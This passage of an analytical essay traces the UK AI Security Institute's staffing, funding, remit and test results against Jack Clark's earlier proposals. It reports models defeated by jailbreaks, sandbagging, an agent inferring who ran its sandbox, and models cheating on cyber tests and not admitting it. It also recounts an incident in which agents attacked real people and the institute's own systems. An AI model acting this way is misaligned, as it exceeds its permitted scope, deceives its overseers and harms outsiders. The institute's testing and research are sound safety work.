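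A body that relies on companies' goodwill has a reason not to offend them. This is close to the capture that Clark warned about, although the institute did publish a report in August 2026 on Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions during its tests. In October 2025 Sunak became a paid adviser to Anthropic, on the condition that he not lobby the UK government for the company or advise it on government contracts until July 2026, two years after he left office.

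Labour replaced Sunak's government in July 2024 and promised that month to legislate on the most powerful models. By 2025 a Labour source was describing the planned bill as "properly in the background", according to Computing's *IT Essentials*. In October 2026 Narayan was preparing amendments to a different measure, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendments would tighten the rules on how companies that run critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches but, as reported, would not give the institute access to models.

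Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, was due in September to present a more radical bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. As Jones described it, the bill would outlaw work on superintelligence in Britain and require ministers to watch for possible precursors and limit them. It is a private member's bill, and such bills seldom become law without government support.

A British statute could not settle the disagreement with Washington. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, has promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek common international safety standards, but Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves.

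## The tests, the staff and the other tasks

### Staff and money

Access to models is useful to a government only if it has people who can test them. In June 2023, Hogarth had found only one AI researcher among DSIT's roughly 1,500 civil servants, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD that April to join. Eleven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said in its first progress report that its research team had more than 50 years of combined experience. Its recruits had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and several AI safety organisations.

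Hogarth kept using years of experience as his main measure of progress. His third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), put the total at 168 years that February. By then 23 technical researchers had joined, and he wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The measure shows how senior a team is, but not whether it can test a model properly.

The institute, often called AISI, had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, according to AISI's *Our fourth progress report* (2024). Clark's plan, published seven months earlier, had called for 15 to 20 people in total, including the leader and the project managers. In its annual report for the year to March 2026, DSIT (2026) put AISI's technical staff at over 100.

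The institute's funding also grew. DSIT set aside £240 million for it over the four financial years from April 2026, an average of £60 million a year. In October 2026 ministers promised another £120 million, as reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

Clark wanted technical staff so that companies could not mislead the government about their own products. But many people with the right skills came from those companies. Geoffrey Irving, who became a research director in 2024, had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. Such recruits can spot a misleading claim but may share some of their former employers' assumptions, a difficulty Clark's essay did not discuss.

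Clark had also asked for one charismatic full-time leader. The taskforce divided that job between its chair, Hogarth, and its director, Ollie Ilott, who had run the prime minister's domestic private office. Ilott knew how to get things done in Whitehall, a skill Clark considered essential but had not assigned to a separate post.

### A narrower mission

On 7 September 2023 the Foundation Model Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Hogarth attributed the change to the risks that frontier systems might pose, such as making cyberattacks or biological weapons easier. The new name did not cover most of the everyday uses of AI that ministers had talked about in April.

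The formal split came at the Bletchley summit in November. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the new institute would continue the safety research and evaluations. DSIT kept the taskforce's two other jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening national capability. Clark had ranked neither of these, so the institute began with a mission much closer to his priorities than the taskforce's had been in April.

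DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the institute three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, carry out basic safety research, and help governments, companies and researchers exchange information voluntarily. One of DSIT's reasons for government testing, which Clark had also given, was that evaluations bearing on national security require very sensitive knowledge.

DSIT also said that the institute "is not a regulator", would not decide whether a company could release a model, and would not declare any system safe. The last limit met one of Conjecture's demands from July, that the government admit evaluations could not certify a model. But the limits also ruled out the conditional release that Clark had imagined.

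The table compares Clark's other requests with what existed by December 2026.

| What Clark asked for | What exists | Match |
|---|---|---|
| A team of 15 to 20, mostly technical | More than 100 technical staff | Far larger |
| Tests for misuse (P1) | Regular tests of help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons | Close |
| Tests for misalignment (P1) | Tests for cheating, sabotage and hidden abilities | Close |
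| Study of effects on society (P2) | Research on persuasion, elections and work, but no focus on bias | Partial |
| A better science of evaluation (P2) | Free testing software and research on methods | Close |
| A short survey of the field every six months (P2) | A large international report and a separate report on trends | Partial |
| Ideas for regulation (P2) | Work with industry on technical practices | Weak |
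| Grants, once the gaps were known (P3) | Two main programmes, from 2024 onwards | Close in timing, larger in scale |

### What the tests found

AISI published its first technical results in May 2024, from tests it had run the month before on publicly available models. It examined their abilities in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, their capacity to act on their own, and the strength of their safeguards. The safeguards failed against even basic "jailbreaks", prompts designed to make a model answer a request it should refuse.

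That spring the institute also publicly released Inspect, the software it used to run such tests. Inspect lets a tester set a model a task, give it tools such as a web browser, and have a second model grade the result. It directly addressed Clark's complaint about poor software. In November 2024 AISI added dozens of ready-made evaluations. Clark had thought the taskforce could help outside scientists by publishing its results, and AISI also gave them Inspect to run tests of their own.

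The joint British and American tests of late 2024 produced the first detailed reports on models tested before release. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, summarised the findings on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Bio risks and broken guardrails*. With access to specialist software, the model matched and sometimes beat human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. Publicly known jailbreaks defeated its safeguards in most cases, but Anthropic still released the model.

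Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* described a much larger exercise covering 22 models, whose names AISI withheld. Testers made 1.8 million attempts to get past the safeguards or have the models carry out forbidden tasks, and recorded more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. Only about 3% of the attempts succeeded, but every model failed some of the time, and an attacker can try repeatedly.

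By 2026 AISI had tested more than 30 models but had published separate reports on only a few. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of results. According to the technology news site DIGIT, models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. That year a model also completed its first expert-level task, one that might require ten years of human experience. The length of some cyber tasks that models could finish unaided was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026 AISI had found that the doubling was speeding up and that the newest models were ahead of its earlier trend.

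The results also depend on how much a tester spends. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps, and it often succeeds if it has more computing time to keep trying. A test that stops it early can make it look less capable than it is. In July 2026 AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Clark had warned about the cost of developing evaluations, and by then running them properly was also expensive.

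Clark's one example of an alignment test was finding out what a model knew about its sandbox, the closed computer environment in which testers run it, and whether it would hide that knowledge. The institute has since studied both questions. In December 2025 it published a comparison of ten methods for detecting "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. In April 2026 it described placing an agent in a sandbox to see what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite the testers' precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

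Models also broke the rules of the tests. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported on cyber tests in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated network. AISI counted a model as cheating if it broke a test's rules about which systems it could attack and how, or if it went outside the task to reach the answer, for instance by searching the internet for a solution or attacking the machine it was running on.

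All five models that AISI tested cheated in some of their runs. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gave the rates over 475 runs each:

- GPT-5.4: 14.1%
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6%
- GPT-5.5: 11.4%
- Claude Opus 4.7: 9.1%
- Claude Mythos Preview: 7.8%

These are probably underestimates, because AISI used another language model to read the records of each run, and that monitor may have missed some cases. More capable models did not cheat more often, so AISI suspected that training methods mattered more than ability.

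A model that cheats by finding the answer through a shortcut may appear to have a skill it lacks. When asked afterwards, the models did not always admit what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning either. AISI checks the records by hand before it publishes a capability result, and says that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has affected its published figures. These checks take time, and the institute expects them to get harder as models improve.

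### The incident of summer 2026

AISI's paper on cheating described a test that staff had accidentally made unsolvable. The model kept trying and attempted to break into the institute's testing systems from a service on the open internet. The attempt failed, and AISI tightened its security. Four days after the paper came out, agents in another cyber test began acting against people outside the institute.

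AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence that the agents had caused real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

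Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. This does not reliably show how often it would do so elsewhere. The runs were not independent, since later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and given the agents internet access to measure how dangerous they could be. It could not tell how far the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise.

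Some of the causes were ordinary mistakes. In a number of runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. The earlier test had the same two problems, an impossible task and an internet connection. But agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so faulty instructions do not fully explain the behaviour.

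On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended the runs and isolated the machines. They also stopped all related evaluations and cut off internal access to the most capable models.

Testing had resumed at least in part by early September, when AISI examined OpenAI's Astra. Later that month it reported that Astra attempted similar unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, this time in simulations. On 1 October AISI described the security changes it had made and said some work remained. In its original report, it had promised tighter control of internet access and monitoring that could block an action as it happened.

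An OpenAI spokesperson told Scientific American that the test conditions did not "reflect ordinary use", while Anthropic's spokesperson called for stronger shared standards for building and securing test environments. Both points are fair, but the conditions were normal for an evaluation. When Clark wrote that officials would learn something even if they struggled with evaluations, he was thinking of models that answered prompts. Once testers give a model tools and an internet connection, their mistakes can also harm people who never agreed to take part.

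The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies data and AI, argued in 2024 that evaluations alone could not establish whether AI products were safe for people in real conditions, because so much depends on how and where people use a model. Hogarth had already accepted part of this in May of that year, when he wrote that many risks would come from the setting in which someone deployed a model.

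AISI's later record supports the criticism. Its most revealing tests use models without their usual safeguards, so they measure how dangerous a model could be but are much less informative about the product people buy. They also missed a risk that appeared only when an agent could reach real people. But evaluations are still worth doing, because AISI found weaknesses in the safeguards of every model in its large jailbreaking exercise and has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to improve their security.

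### The lower-ranked tasks

Within its first 11 weeks, the taskforce began studying AI's effects on society, a second-tier task in Clark's essay. It brought in two researchers from the Collective Intelligence Project to develop social evaluations. DSIT's plans for the institute that November included tests for bias, discrimination and effects on democracy. In 2024 Hogarth hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead this work.

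Ministers narrowed the institute's remit in February 2025, when they renamed it. DSIT's *Performance report* attributed the new name to a focus on the risks AI poses to national security, and the government said the institute would not focus on bias. Clark had suggested combining existing bias tests into one suite, but the institute instead published studies of how people use chatbots for political information and whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. In December 2025 the journal *Science* published its large-scale experiments on how conversational AI persuades people. These subjects fit a security body more easily than bias does, since a hostile state could use a persuasive chatbot. They also fit Clark's suggestion that the taskforce study how the harms it found in models might spread through society.

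His idea of a brief survey every six months grew into a much larger international scientific report on advanced AI, which governments agreed to at Bletchley. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and the institute served as its secretariat. Representatives of 30 countries, the European Union and the UN contributed to the interim version of May 2024, which summarised existing research and made no policy recommendations. Clark's complaint about policy bodies "producing paper" could apply here, although a report prepared with many governments has a diplomatic use that another survey by experts would not. The complaint applies less to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, because AISI based that on its own tests, including some on models that others could not examine in the same way.

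AISI opened its first main grant programme in October 2024, offering up to £200,000 a project, and announced 20 awards in April 2025. A second programme, the Alignment Project, chose its first 60 projects in February 2026, by which time AISI and its partners had raised £27 million. Clark had advised the taskforce to hold off on grants until its own testing showed where the gaps were. AISI roughly followed that order, since it had been testing models for months before it opened the first programme. Judging by the sums, though, it seems to have thought more highly of grants than he did.

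The institute has been most cautious about regulation. On 12 October 2026 it set out the technical practices it thought AI developers most urgently needed, and said it would work with industry and others to develop them. It has no power to make them compulsory. Later that month Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. Two reasons for its caution are Clark's warning about making enemies inside government and the institute's reliance on companies' goodwill.

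### Whether the essay made a difference

Hogarth did not mention Clark's essay in his first, third or fourth progress report. In the first, he quoted Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, on the government's lack of expertise, and Sam Altman of OpenAI on the public sector's "lack of will" to lead on innovation. He may still have read Clark's essay, since progress reports seldom list everything their writers have read.

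The institute's resemblance to the essay is weak evidence that Clark influenced it, because others had already given his main advice. The AI Council had proposed government testing before the essay appeared, as had Blair and Hague, and Sunak had already asked Hogarth for a research team. Rajkumar, who according to Hogarth had shaped much of the government's work on frontier AI safety, had been in post since April.

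Advice more particular to Clark is a better test, and the results are mixed. He wanted a small team, but by September the taskforce was planning to increase its research staff tenfold. He recommended commercial cloud computing, but the taskforce turned to the data science team in the prime minister's office for help with computing. It wanted the computing power partly for fine-tuning, or training an existing model further. Clark had advised against acquiring the skills to train models, though he was mainly thinking of the expense of building one from scratch.

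The delay in awarding grants fits Clark's advice, but a new organisation might have waited anyway while it hired staff. The essay may have given officials more confidence in a plan they already favoured, or helped them explain it. Clark's private memos to people in policy might have done the same, and the public record does not show whether the essay or the memos changed a decision.
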